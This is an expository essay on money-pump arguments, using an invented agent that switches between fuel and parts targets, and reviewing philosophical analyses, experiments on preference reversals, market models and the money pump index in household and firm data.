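A trader who knows about the memory rule can get around it by making each new holding better than every earlier one in at least one respect. To do this, he only needs to add a little of whichever good the agent currently wants. Suppose fuel and parts now come in tenths of a unit, and the agent starts with (9, 12).

| Trade | Active goal | Agent gives | Agent gets | Holding after |
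|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fuel | 3 parts | 2 fuel | (11, 9) |
| 2 | parts | 3 fuel | 3.1 parts | (8, 12.1) |
| 3 | fuel | 7.1 parts | 3.1 fuel | (11.1, 5) |
| 4 | parts | 9.1 fuel | 7.2 parts | (2, 12.2) |
| 5 | fuel | 11.2 parts | 9.2 fuel | (11.2, 1) |

After each trade from the second on, the agent has a tenth of a unit more of the good it wanted than it has ever had. No earlier holding dominates a later one, so the memory rule permits all five trades. Yet the agent's parts have fallen from 12 to 1, in exchange for 2.2 units of fuel. It started one unit of fuel short of its targets and ends nine parts short.

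The same method makes the fee pump work again. The agent pays 1 to go from (9, 11) to (11, 9), then another 1 to go to (9, 11.1), which gives it more parts than it has ever held. The trader next offers it (11.1, 9), then (9, 11.2), and so on, for a fee of 1 each time. If the agent starts with 100 in money, after 50 rounds it will have spent it all and will hold 9 units of fuel and 16 of parts. It will still be short of fuel, and the 5 units of parts it gained will all be above target.

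The agent could respond by ignoring any amount above target. In the drain with bribes, it would count its first holding as (9, 10) and the offer of (8, 12.1) as (8, 10), so it would refuse the second trade. It would refuse the second trade of the revived fee pump for a similar reason.

But the trader can still exploit the agent if it starts with both goals below target, because he can then add his bribes below the target, where the agent values them. If the agent starts with 5 units of fuel and 9 parts, or (5, 9), the trader can take it to (10, 3), then (4, 9.1), (10, 3.1), (3, 9.2), (10, 3.2), (2, 9.3), (10, 3.3), and (1, 9.4). Each trade raises the active goal, and no holding is dominated by an earlier one, even though the agent ignores anything above target. Over the whole sequence, the agent gives up 4 units of fuel for 0.4 of a part.

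To recognize this as a bad deal, the agent has to judge that 0.4 of a part doesn't make up for 4 units of fuel. That requires at least a rough exchange rate between the two goods, which the strict switching rule doesn't provide.

The constraint rule would stop this sequence after the first trade without such judgement or any memory, because an agent with 10 units of fuel would refuse to go below 10. The agent would also refuse some good trades.

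## Whether the agent loses by its own standards

A money-pump argument works only if the agent loses by its own standards. Rabinowicz (2006), in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments*, describes such arguments as putting a person in a situation where he will act to his guaranteed disadvantage. The standard is clear for Mr. S., because *Money-Pump Arguments* holds his preferences constant throughout the offers. The fuel-and-parts agent ranks holdings by fuel at one moment and by parts at the next, so it isn't obvious which ranking determines whether it has lost.

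### One preference or two

We can describe the agent as having a single preference that covers histories as well as holdings, where a history is the full record of what it held and paid. On this description, the agent doesn't change its mind when it ranks by fuel at X (9, 11) and by parts at Y (11, 9), just as a person doesn't when they want an umbrella in the rain and sunglasses in the sun. If the agent pays 2 to go from X to Y and back, it has acted against its own preference, because it ranks X without the payments above X with them.

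The other way is to treat the agent as a series of selves, some wanting fuel and some wanting parts, who take turns trading the same property. Each self's preferences are consistent. The trader profits from the disagreement between selves, much as he did with the married couple who traded x away and back.

The first two trades of the drain leave the agent with less of both goods, so they are a loss on either description. By the tenth trade, the agent has gone from (9, 12) to (9, 2), and the selves no longer agree that it has lost. The parts self has lost ten units, but a self that cared only about fuel would have lost nothing.

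In the fee pump the agent loses only money. Gustafsson says in a footnote to *Money-Pump Arguments* that freely losing money isn't irrational if you don't prefer having more of it. But the agent seems to care about money, because it refuses any fee above 1, so both selves are 2 worse off.

People can agree that the agent loses without agreeing that anyone made a mistake. If the agent has a single preference, its trades have frustrated that preference. But if it is two selves, each made the trade it wanted and caused the other's loss.

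### Expecting to change one's mind

Rabinowicz compares cyclic preferences with a problem about belief. The Reflection principle requires people's present probabilities to agree with those they expect to have later. In symbols, P(H | P′(H) = k) = k, where P is someone's probability now, P′ is her probability later, and H is any hypothesis. For example, supposing she will later give H a probability of one half, she should give it one half now.

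Sometimes there are good grounds for violating this. Suppose a woman thinks there is a one in five chance that someone will brainwash her into giving H a probability of only 1/2. On the supposition that this happens, she now gives H a probability of 3/4, because she expects her later doubts to be unfounded. A bookmaker can offer her three bets:

- Today, she can pay 1 for a bet that returns 5 if her later probability for H is 1/2.
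- Today, she can pay 15 for a bet that returns 20 if H is true. She gets her 15 back if her later probability isn't 1/2.
- Later, if her probability has become 1/2, the bookmaker will give her 10 in exchange for a promise to pay him 20 if H is true.

Each bet is fair by her probabilities when he offers it, but she loses 1 overall whether or not the brainwashing happens. If it doesn't happen, she loses 1 on the first bet and gets a refund on the second. If it does, she gains 4 on the first bet, but the third cancels the second at a loss of 5, because she pays 15 to buy back what she sold for 10.

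Foresight alone may not protect her. Suppose the bookmaker adds a small bonus to each bet and will offer the third bet whatever she does today. She knows that her later self will accept the third bet, so refusing the first two would only cost her the bonuses.

Rabinowicz doesn't think this shows she is irrational. We can judge beliefs and preferences by their consequences, but also by the grounds for having them, and she has good grounds for distrusting her later self. He suggests that the same might be true of cyclic preferences, though he admits the comparison is open to challenge. The woman expects her judgement to deteriorate, while Mr. S. expects to keep exactly the preferences he has now.

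The fuel-and-parts agent is more like the woman in that it can foresee that its ranking will change. But her later self is mistaken about the evidence, whereas the agent at Y is right that it is short of parts, which makes it harder to blame either of the agent's selves. On the other hand, other people brainwash the woman, while the agent's goal changes because of its own rule and, in the fee pump, because of a trade it could have refused.

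Rabinowicz also divides the three bets between a married couple. If a wife thinks her husband is too sceptical about H, the bookmaker can sell her the first two bets and her husband the third. As a couple they lose money, but neither has done anything irrational. Rabinowicz thinks the case is essentially the same when one person's earlier and later selves disagree.

### Reasonable choices that add up badly

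*Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (Hedden 2013) examines a range of such cases. One, from Derek Parfit, concerns a 20-year-old Russian nobleman who is a fervent leftist but knows that he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now that will send $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing ones. He prefers to sign now, whatever he does later, and at 60 he will prefer to give to the right whether or not he signed. So he makes both donations, which cancel out, although at both ages he would prefer making neither to making both.

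The fee pump doesn't have this structure, because the agent's goal changes only if it accepts the first trade, and an agent with foresight can prevent the change by refusing. But a routine delivery can change the goal whether or not the agent trades. Suppose, in another invented example, that the agent holds (8, 8) on Monday. Both goals are below target, so fuel is active. Its supplier will bring 2 units of fuel overnight, so on Tuesday fuel will have reached its target and parts will be active. On Monday a trader offers 1 unit of fuel for 2 parts. On Tuesday he will offer 1 part for 2 units of fuel, whether or not the agent accepted the first trade. The table gives the agent's final holding in each case.

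| | Refuses on Tuesday | Accepts on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses on Monday | (10, 8) | (8, 9) |
| Accepts on Monday | (11, 6) | (9, 7) |

Accepting on Monday gets the agent more fuel whatever it does on Tuesday, and accepting on Tuesday gets it more parts whatever it did on Monday. So it makes both trades and finishes with (9, 7), when refusing both would have left it with (10, 8). Looking ahead doesn't help, because even if the agent predicts on Monday that it will accept Tuesday's offer, it will finish with 9 units of fuel if it accepts now and 8 if it doesn't.

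This is stronger evidence against goal switching than the fee pump, because the agent knows every offer in advance, reasons correctly, and still ends up worse off by both its goals. That alone doesn't show that the agent is irrational. Hedden reconstructs the argument that it is, which holds that a set of preferences is irrational if it can put you in a situation where, whatever you do, you will have done something you ought not to have done. The nobleman ought to sign, and at 60 he ought to give to the political right, but he ought not to do both.

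Hedden rejects the last part. He thinks that rationality can only require you to make decisions that you can make at the time. Suppose a hiker could ford a swollen creek but seriously doubts that she could. It would be strange to call her irrational for looking for another crossing. She can be sure of what she decides, so we should assess her decision. By this standard, the nobleman makes one reasonable decision at 20 and another at 60. He never decides to make both donations, so there is no third decision to criticise.

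He isn't always blameless on this view. If at 20 he believed that he would carry out whatever he decided, he should have decided both to sign and never to give to the right, and it was irrational to leave the second choice open. So Hedden's verdict depends on what the agent believes about its own self-control. An agent that follows the strict switching rule, and knows that it will, can't make such a decision on Monday.

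Gustafsson applies standards of rationality to series of choices, such as his ban on knowingly paying for what you could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments* he assumes that if a series of choices violates a requirement of rationality, and the person's beliefs and preferences aren't irrational, then at least one of the choices was irrational. Neither of the agent's trades looks irrational given its goal at the time, so the fault would have to lie in its preferences. But wanting fuel on Monday seems fine, as does wanting parts on Tuesday, and only the combination causes trouble. Gustafsson doesn't have to judge such combinations, because his agents never change their preferences. Anyone who extends his argument to agents that do will also have to call the nobleman irrational, along with the many people who can foresee a change of taste and can't prevent it.

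Hedden leaves room for other criticisms. He sketches an argument that cyclic preferences are irrational because a preference should reflect having more reason to want one thing than another, and the relation "more reason" can't be cyclic. The fuel-and-parts agent can answer that its reasons change with its stocks. This is partly right, since having plenty of fuel is a reason to want more of it less, but it is hardly a reason not to care whether a trade takes 2 units or all 11. It is therefore easier to criticize the agent for neglecting a goal than for switching between goals, and that criticism applies even if no trader exploits the agent.

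The philosopher Samuel Fullhart argues that a normative theory can defeat its own aims and still be consistent, guide action and serve as a standard for criticism. The strict switching rule may be consistent in that sense. But its purpose is to get the agent 10 units of each good, and an owner who saw the agent finish with (9, 7) instead of (10, 8) would have good reason to replace the rule.

### Paying to tie one's own hands

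Whether we treat the agent as having one preference or as being two selves matters more when it pays 1 for Y because it knows it would swap a free Y back for X.

If the agent has a single preference, it has paid for something it could have had for nothing. One might object that the agent couldn't really have kept Y for free, because it couldn't make its later self refuse the swap. Gustafsson considers the same objection on behalf of Mr. S. He replies that he is criticising Mr. S.'s preferences, because their structure makes the free option unavailable, and not the first payment, which does seem rational given those preferences. The corresponding reply here would be that the agent's switching is at fault.

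If the agent is two selves, the fuel self has bought 2 units of fuel for 1, and would otherwise have finished with 9 units. It is like someone who puts a lock on a cupboard he shares with a housemate. The lock would be a waste of money if they trusted each other, but since they don't, it may be sensible.

This defence fails when the price goes up. In the three-stage version of the sequence, the agent pays 3 for Y, though it could have had X for nothing by taking every free swap. The agent will pay at most 1 more for a position with more of the good it wants, so even the fuel self would rather have X for nothing than Y for 3, and so would the parts self. At a price of 3, the agent therefore loses by both selves' standards, and only the payment of 1 can pass as a reasonable purchase.

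### The same goods by a different route

The agent may care about how it got its holding as well as what the holding is. A family that pays to go to the seaside and pays again to come home ends up where it started with less money, but the railway hasn't exploited it. The same might be true of the agent. If one inspector will check on Monday that it has 10 units of fuel, and another will check on Tuesday that it has 10 parts, it pays the two fees in the fee pump to pass both inspections.

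Other appeals to how an outcome was reached are less convincing. Mr. S. prefers A less $25 to B, but he might claim to prefer B to "A less $25 when I could have kept A". He could then refuse to pay upfront. Gustafsson replies that if people may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, no series of choices could count against their preferences, because a more detailed description would always remove the conflict. He proposes to treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires us to be indifferent between them.

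He illustrates this with a person who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but would go mountaineering if the only alternative were to stay at home. These preferences form a cycle only if staying at home is the same outcome in both choices. Staying at home to avoid the mountains would make the person a coward, but staying at home instead of going to Rome would not. Gustafsson thinks it is rational to care about being a coward, though not about which alternative one turned down, so these are two different outcomes and the preferences are not cyclic.

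A technical worry about the proposal is that it would count outcomes you can tell apart as the same. If you can taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and with three, but not between one lump and two or between two and three, you should presumably be indifferent within each of the last two pairs. All three cups would then count as the same outcome. Gustafsson answers that you can distinguish the one-lump cup from the two-lump cup indirectly, because only the one-lump cup tastes different from the three-lump cup.

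By Gustafsson's test, passing an inspection is a real difference, but merely having been to Y and back is not. This makes it hard to describe the fuel-and-parts agent as having a single preference. If only goods and money may matter, the agent would have to strictly prefer Y to X and also X to Y, which is impossible by definition. It would then be following a rule that fits no ranking of holdings, and there would be no single preference for the pump to discredit. If other things may matter too, the agent can have a single preference, but the fees may have bought something it wanted.

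The test also depends on a view about what it is rational to care about, which Gustafsson acknowledges goes beyond a purely formal theory of decision. Some stamp collectors enjoy swapping for its own sake, and someone who doesn't consider them irrational can treat the agent's fees as the cost of a hobby.

### Telling the descriptions apart

We could find out whether the agent has one preference or two by asking it to rank the same two complete histories, once when it holds X and once when it holds Y. In both histories it takes Y for free, but in one it keeps Y and in the other it then swaps back to X for free. If the two rankings match, the agent has a single preference, and if they reverse, its preference has changed. In practice, we could let the agent leave binding instructions while it holds X about what to do when it holds Y, then see whether it wants to cancel them once it has Y.

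The agent that paid 1 to prevent its own later trade has in effect taken this test. At X it ranked keeping Y first, and it correctly predicted that it would no longer do so at Y, so the description with two selves fits it better. The myopic agent can't take the test, because its rule compares only what it has with what the trader is offering now. Its behaviour in the fee pump is compatible with either description.

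To test whether the agent values the route, the trader could offer the whole round trip, from X to Y and straight back, as a single deal for 2. An agent that loves swapping might accept, but the strict switching rule requires the agent to refuse because the deal doesn't get it any more fuel. The trader could also vary how long the agent gets to hold Y. If the agent will pay more for a month than for a second, it is probably paying for the use of the fuel. Under the strict switching rule, time makes no difference, so the agent would pay 1 for Y even if it knew it would trade Y back a second later.

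## Whether anyone can collect: markets, experiments and household purchases

So far, the trader has known what the agent holds and wants, nobody else has made the agent an offer, swaps have cost the trader nothing, and the agent has never caught on. If a money pump needs all these conditions at once, an agent could be open to one for its whole life and never lose anything. Gustafsson would still call such an agent irrational, since he doesn't think rationality can depend on luck, but its owner might reasonably decide not to fix it.

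Real cases are hard to find. In the online forum thread *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, the original poster had looked for one on and off for a few months. Bank overdraft fees, Weight Watchers and the exploitation of addicts all came close, but none involved leading a victim through a cycle of trades among things he wanted. Explanations offered in the thread include that the right conditions seldom occur together, that the gains are too small to bother with, and that people recognize this sort of trick and refuse to take part.

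### What the trader needs

To collect repeatedly from the fuel-and-parts agent, again an invented example, the trader needs a fair idea of its stocks and targets. If the agent started the fee pump with just one more part, the first swap would meet both targets, and the trader would earn only one fee. He doesn't need to know which goal is active, because he can offer the swap in both directions and let the agent choose.

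The trader also needs to control the offers. At X (9, 11) or Y (11, 9), anyone else can end the pump, even unknowingly, by selling the agent the one unit it lacks for one unit of the other good. If there is a one in ten chance before each of the trader's offers that someone else makes this swap first, he will collect an average of 9 fees from an agent that could have paid him 100.

The trades also have to be reversible. If the agent burns its new fuel on the day it arrives, it has none to trade back when it wants parts. Services such as haircuts are even worse for the trader because they can't be returned at all.

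The trader also has to cover the cost of delivering the goods. The agent pays at most 1 per trade, so the trader won't run the pump if delivery costs 1.20. If delivery costs 0.80, he will run it, but he keeps at most 20 of every 100 the agent pays and spends the rest on transport. The agent's loss can therefore be much larger than anyone's gain, and a pump that isn't profitable enough to attract a professional could still be expensive for an agent that happens to make the same trades on an ordinary exchange.

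Finding a victim also takes resources. One participant in the forum thread describes money pumping as a contest of computing power, in which one side looks for inconsistencies and the other tries to remove them. If the victim will notice after a few rounds, those rounds must earn enough to cover the cost of the search.

### Learning to refuse

As Frederic Schick pointed out, the victim can also notice what is happening and stop. This requires less reasoning than backward induction, because he only has to look at how much money he has lost. A fuel-and-parts agent that stopped trading after five round trips would have lost 10. The strict switching rule doesn't allow the agent to stop, but in an organization, the people who read the accounts could notice the losses and stop the trading.

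Laboratory experiments provide some evidence that people learn. They mostly concern preference reversals, which Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found in three experiments reported in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. Their subjects chose between two bets, one with a better chance of winning and the other with a bigger prize, and later put a price on each bet separately. People who had chosen the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward.

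A trader could exploit this in three steps. Suppose a man prefers the safer bet but values it at $4 and the riskier one at $6. The trader sells him the riskier bet for $6, swaps it for the safer one, and buys that back for $4. The man ends up with no bets and $2 less than he started with.

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien made trades of this kind with their subjects in an experiment published in 1985. The subjects kept reversing their preferences about as often, but by smaller amounts. Chu and Chu also traded against their subjects in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (1990), and the reversals died away after a few rounds. Other researchers have found a similar decline without a trader, in repeated auctions with immediate feedback. Reversals appear in the first round, but by the fifth the bids generally agree with the bidders' choices.

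This supports Schick, especially as losses of this kind don't last long even in experiments, where the experimenter has advantages that few traders have. He controls every offer, pays nothing for delivery, and has the subject sitting in front of him.

But the experiments used gambles, and no subject was short of one thing and then of another. Correcting a price is also easier than giving up a way of choosing. A subject who has valued a bet too highly can bid less next time, whereas an agent at Y really is short of parts and has a good reason to want more. The quick repetition probably also helps subjects learn, because a cycle of trades is easier to recognize when it takes two minutes than when it takes several months.

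According to an anecdote in the forum thread, an acquaintance of one participant would buy a new games console, realize he couldn't pay his rent, and sell the console for much less than he had paid. A few months later he would repeat much the same cycle. His friends apparently liked him because they got cheap things from him.

This is hearsay about one man, and another participant thought he was just bad at budgeting. But he resembles the fuel-and-parts agent. He buys a console as if he had no rent to pay, then sells it as if he would never want another. A shop and his friends take the other side of these trades, without anyone having to plan it. By each new round, he had forgotten whatever he learned from the last one or stopped caring about it.

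### Competing traders

Competition among would-be exploiters may protect even a consumer who never learns. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in a competitive market no consumer takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with, often called a Dutch book, although a monopolist could exploit the same consumer. The theorem allows consumers to have any beliefs about their own future behaviour, but it assumes that their preferences are time-separable, meaning that the value of a stream of consumption is the sum of separate values for each period.

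Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, a lecture, works through an example. A woman will consume some amount on each of three days, c₁, c₂ and c₃, and whatever the day, she gives each later day half the weight of the present one:

- On day 1, she values the stream at ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃).
- On day 2, she values what is left at ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃.

On day 1 she gives days 2 and 3 equal weight, but on day 2 she gives day 3 only half as much weight as day 2. She doesn't foresee this change. She starts with 3 units for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3.

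| | One trader at a time | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After the trade on day 1 | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
| After the trade on day 2 | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |

A lone trader notices that on day 1 she would like to spread what she has for the last two days more evenly. He does this for her and keeps about 0.17 of a unit, the most he can take without leaving her worse off by her own reckoning that day. On day 2 she wants more now and less tomorrow, so he rearranges the last two days again and keeps another 0.16. She ends up with less on all three days.

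When traders compete for the agent's business, they offer her better prices until she can exchange one unit on one day for one unit on another. Her preferences still lead her to make the same two kinds of trade, but she ends up with exactly what she started with, and nobody profits.

In a competitive market, people whose preferences make them vulnerable to money pumps need not become any poorer. This weakens the argument, described by Laibson, that such preferences must be rare because people are seldom seen trading themselves into poverty.

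Competition would also help the fuel-and-parts agent, though less completely. Rival traders would undercut each other's fees until they only covered the cost of carrying out a swap. If that cost were zero, the agent could swap between X and Y forever without losing money. If delivery cost 0.30, the agent would still pay 0.30 per swap, all of it for transport. A rival might also offer the one-for-one swap that ends the pump, since he would earn a fee from it and has no reason to protect another trader's income.

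In an earlier version of the argument, Yariv and Laibson (2004) concluded that when trading has a cost, Dutch books are plausible only if people are wrong about their own future behaviour. An agent that applies the strict switching rule to each trade as it comes makes no predictions about itself, so it remains open to such exploitation.

The theorem also probably does not cover such an agent. Whether the agent wants fuel depends on how much it has left from yesterday, and it has no fixed list of daily values to add up. According to *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, a consumer whose tastes change is in general vulnerable to a money pump, but she is safe in a market if she meets a different condition, which the paper calls effective consistency. So a consumer can be safe without satisfying Laibson and Yariv's assumption, but she must satisfy some other condition instead, and the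 strict switching rule was not designed to do that.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that trading makes people better off. In another of Laibson's examples, a woman knows how her preferences will change and starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for the three days. After trading in a competitive market, she ends up with 3, 2 and 1. Her total is the same, so nobody has pumped her, but on each of the three days she would have been happier with the original arrangement.

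On day 1, she can't guarantee that she will keep to the original arrangement. If she leaves 2 units for day 2 and 1.5 for day 3, on day 2 she will trade away some of day 3's share and consume 2.33 units that day and 1.17 the next. Knowing this, she prefers to use more on day 1. This is much the same problem as in the overnight fuel delivery example, where two sensible trades left the agent worse off. Laibson notes that she could buy a binding contract to prevent it, but only if she foresaw the problem and no third party could undo the contract.

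### Money that sellers do collect

Markets can also help exploiters. In *Money Pumps in the Market*, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008) consider people who look at one previous buyer of a lottery ticket and buy one themselves if that person did well. A seller can profit by offering them a bad lottery, since some of its previous buyers will have won. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that this exploitation can also occur through a market in which people trade an asset with no intrinsic value, each hoping to do as well as someone who traded it before. These buyers misjudge how much the asset will earn them, whereas Laibson's consumer misjudges only what she will want.

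Hidden charges are a more familiar case. Laibson looked up a printer that cost $29.99 with its first set of cartridges. Printing 500 pages a month for four years would cost another $2,400 in ink. In a survey he cites, only 3 percent of printer buyers said they had known the price of ink per page when they bought the printer.

An honest competitor may not put a stop to this, as Laibson explains using a model he developed with Xavier Gabaix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank account costs $100 a year to run. Half the customers don't think about penalty fees and pay $60 in them, while the other half go to $10 worth of trouble to avoid them. Competing banks will charge $70 for the account, because $70 plus an average of $30 in fees covers the $100 cost. The careless customers pay $130 in total, and the careful ones effectively pay $80.

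An honest bank would have to charge $100. It could advertise that its rivals' fees are a trap, and some careless customers would learn from the advertisement. But once they knew about the fees, they could avoid them and pay $80 at their current bank, so the honest bank would have spent money on advertising without giving them a reason to switch.

Evidence suggests that sellers make money from this kind of neglect. Laibson reports an experiment by Hossain and Morgan, who ran 80 auctions on eBay and varied the shipping charge. A sale brought in $7.54 on average with free shipping and $10.14, including the charge, when shipping was $3.99. Bidders lowered their bids when they had to pay for shipping, but by too little to offset the charge.

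The eBay buyers each bought something once and nobody bought it back, so they weren't caught in a money pump. But like the fuel-and-parts agent, they paid attention to one part of a deal and gave too little weight to another. The agent makes this mistake on a larger scale when it hands over 12 parts for a unit of fuel. The eBay result therefore supports the idea that a trader can profit when someone neglects a goal. There is much less evidence of losses that come from switching goals and wanting the first thing back, and the man with the games consoles is about the best example.

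### The money pump index

Economists have tried to estimate, in dollars, how exploitable ordinary shoppers are. They compare what a shopper paid for goods with what the same goods would have cost at another time. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026) give an example with two goods in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*. In the first month the prices are 1 and 2, and a woman buys one unit of the first good and two of the second. In the second month the prices are 2 and 1, and she buys two of the first and one of the second. She spends 5 each month, but she would have spent only 4 each month if she had bought the two bundles in the opposite order.

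A middleman who knew this could sell her the bundle she wanted each month at the going price, while buying the other one for himself. After two months he would have bought and sold exactly the same goods and made a profit of 2. In general, if she buys bundle x at prices p and bundle x′ at prices p′, the profit is

p · (x − x′) + p′ · (x′ − x)

where p · x is the cost of x at prices p. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, divide this by what she spent on the bundles and call the result the money pump index. In the example it is 2 out of 10, or 20 percent.

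They count only cases in which her purchases contradict each other. For example, she might buy x when x′ was cheaper, which suggests she prefers x, and another time buy x′ when x was cheaper, which suggests the reverse. They also count longer cycles, in which she seems to prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x.

Echenique and colleagues calculated the index for 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. They used more than 100,000 recorded purchases in 14 categories, such as coffee, cereal and ice cream, and grouped them into four-week periods so that people who stocked up during sales wouldn't look inconsistent. This gave each household 26 periods, or 325 pairs of periods to compare.

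Of the 494 households, 396 contradicted themselves at least once. The typical contradiction was small, with an index of about 6 percent, or $12.80 on an average month's food bill of $213. Contradictions were also infrequent, with a median of two pairs out of the 325. Six percent of two months' spending is about $26, so a household with two such pairs could have saved very roughly $50 over two years in which it spent more than $5,500. The index was higher for households that were older, poorer or less educated.

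Errors in the recorded prices may explain some of this apparent inconsistency. The records contained the shelf price, but people with coupons paid less. Echenique and colleagues therefore tested whether such errors could account for the contradictions they found. If the errors were as variable as the coupon discounts, none of the contradictions was large enough to rule out a rational shopper at the usual 5 percent level. If the errors were a fifth as large, about 5 percent of the contradictions were. They acknowledge that the test leans toward finding people rational, but they consider the margin convincing.

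This doesn't show that the shoppers have well-ordered preferences. Echenique and colleagues also simulated households that divided the same budgets among the goods at random, and on average only three or four out of 494 contradicted themselves. They regard this as a weakness of random choice as a benchmark, but it also means that a record without contradictions would be little evidence of how a shopper chose.

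Nobody collected the $12.80, either. Echenique and colleagues call their middleman "a fictional character" and take no position on whether real ones drive inconsistent people out of the market. To earn the money, he would have had to store bacon and ice cream for months and persuade the household to buy from him rather than the shop. The household would have been no worse off, because it would have paid the same prices for the same food. The index measures how much the household could have saved by buying the same things in a different order. In the fee pump, by contrast, the agent keeps the money if it refuses to trade.

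With 26 periods there are about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible circles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only those with up to four purchases. In a comment on the article, Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013) showed that computing the average or median index over all of a household's contradictions is too hard to be practical for large sets of supermarket records. According to Lanier and colleagues, they proposed finding the single circle with the largest index instead. Researchers now use the index alongside other measures of consistency, as in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025), which draws on the purchases of 1,055 supermarket customers.

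Lanier and colleagues prefer to calculate the total that a middleman could make from all of a shopper's purchases by buying them in the most profitable order. They also show that, if prices and purchases keep following the same pattern, he only needs to know how often each price occurs and how often she buys each bundle. In the long run, he will make as much per month as someone who could foresee every future price and purchase.

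### When purchases contain no pump

The total is zero, and nobody can profit from reordering the purchases, when a shopper gives each bundle x a value U(x) in money and always buys the one with the greatest value less cost, U(x) − p · x. Economists call this utility quasilinear, or linear in money, because a dollar is worth the same to her however many she has.

The proof takes a few lines. Let xᵗ be what she buys in month t, at prices pᵗ, and let yᵗ be what the middleman buys that month. Because xᵗ was her best choice at those prices,

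U(xᵗ) − pᵗ · xᵗ ≥ U(yᵗ) − pᵗ · yᵗ

When we add this up over all the months, the values of U on the left and right cancel out, because the middleman buys the same bundles as she does in a different order. Her total spending therefore can't be more than his, so he makes no profit.

Conversely, if there is no profitable way to reorder somebody's purchases, and so no money pump, then some utility function that is linear in money fits them all. Lanier and colleagues credit this result to Brown and Calsamiglia (2007).

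This is a demanding standard, and sensible people can fail it. In another invented example, a man buys one bottle of wine in a month when it costs 1, gets a pay rise, and buys two bottles in a month when it costs 2. A middleman could have bought two bottles in the first month and one in the second for a total of 4, while the man paid 5. By this definition the man is a money pump, even though he simply bought more wine after his pay rose. Echenique and colleagues wouldn't count him as one, because he didn't spend enough in the first month to buy two bottles, and so didn't show that he preferred one bottle to two.

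Lanier and colleagues prove that the total a middleman could make from someone who fails the test equals the utility she wasted, measured in money, under the utility function that makes this waste smallest. Allen and Rehbeck, who proposed this measure, interpret the wasted utility as satisficing. A satisficer will often miss a better option, and the measure gives a lower limit on the resulting loss. But it can't distinguish someone who stopped looking too soon from someone who kept changing goals.

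### Whether the index would detect goal switching

None of these studies looked for people who pursue whichever goal is below target, and none recorded the households' targets or which goal they were pursuing when they shopped. Echenique and colleagues come closest by considering a shopper who uses one utility function for some purchases and another for the rest. They show that even a tiny change in prices can make her contradict herself, but only if the goods she is switching to become more expensive relative to the others. They also show that the index is larger when the two functions lead her to buy very different things.

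Suppose the fuel-and-parts agent buys a fresh supply each month. In the first month it cares more about fuel and buys 11 units of fuel and 9 of parts. In the second it cares more about parts and buys 9 units of fuel and 11 of parts. If fuel costs 1.10 and parts 1.00 in the first month, and the prices are reversed in the second, the agent has bought more of each good when it was expensive. It could have saved 0.40 by buying the two bundles in the opposite order, and the index is just under 1 percent. If the prices had moved the other way, the agent would have bought more of each good when it was cheap, and the index would have been zero even though its goals had changed just as much.

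Echenique and colleagues encountered this problem with ice cream. People want more of it in summer, so if the seasons change their preferences, comparing summer with winter should produce a larger index than comparing two seasons of low demand. But the index was 1.52 percent between summer and winter, and 2.16 percent between winter and spring. They generally take their results to mean that preferences are stable, but they also mention evidence that shops tend to lower the price of a food when demand for it is highest. A household that wanted more ice cream in July would then have found it on sale, and its change in preference would have looked like a response to the lower price.

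## Firms that attend to their goals in turn

Household shopping records don't include targets. Researchers who study firms seldom see targets either, but they estimate them from a firm's past results or from those of similar firms. They can then check whether firms that are short of a target behave differently from firms that have met it. According to *Structuring the situation*, well over 200 studies bear on this theory, most of them with profit as the goal. Only a few look at two or more goals, so only those few could show a firm switching between goals.

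### Profit first, then size

Greve (2008), in *A behavioral theory of firm growth*, studied general insurers, which cover things like cars and houses. He proposed that managers set a target size for their firm by looking at other firms. Insurers below this target grew more than others, especially if they had met their performance goals. According to Hu (2012), in *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals*, this appears to be the first quantitative demonstration that firms attend to goals in sequence, financial performance first and then size.

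An insurer that followed the strict switching rule, with profit first, would ignore its size completely until it met its profit target. Greve's finding is a matter of degree, so it fits gradual weighting at least as well as strict switching, and it also fits the constraint rule.

These rules differ once the insurer starts to grow. Growth can hurt profits, and Hu cites the economist Edith Penrose, who argued in 1959 that planning for growth distracts managers from keeping costs down. Under the strict switching rule, the insurer would let its profits fall below target, give up business to restore them, and then be too small again. Under the constraint rule, it would stop growing before its profits fell that far. Greve's result concerns what makes insurers grow, but a trader would also need to know what makes them stop and whether they then pay to undo the growth.

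### Three goals for one car

Hu followed 152 car models sold in the United States between 1980 and 2009. Each had ratings from 1 to 5 for fuel efficiency, safety and reliability, mostly from the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Hu assumed the target for each rating was the average for cars of the same type, such as small cars or SUVs, and estimated how much the rating would change by the following year.

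The table gives the changes in fuel efficiency that Hu's estimates imply, relative to a car that is exactly on target for efficiency and has met its other targets.

| Fuel efficiency this year | Change if safety is on target | Change if safety is short |
|---|---|---|
| One point below target | +0.30 | +0.55 |
| On target | 0 | −0.19 |
| One point above target | −0.71 | −0.56 |

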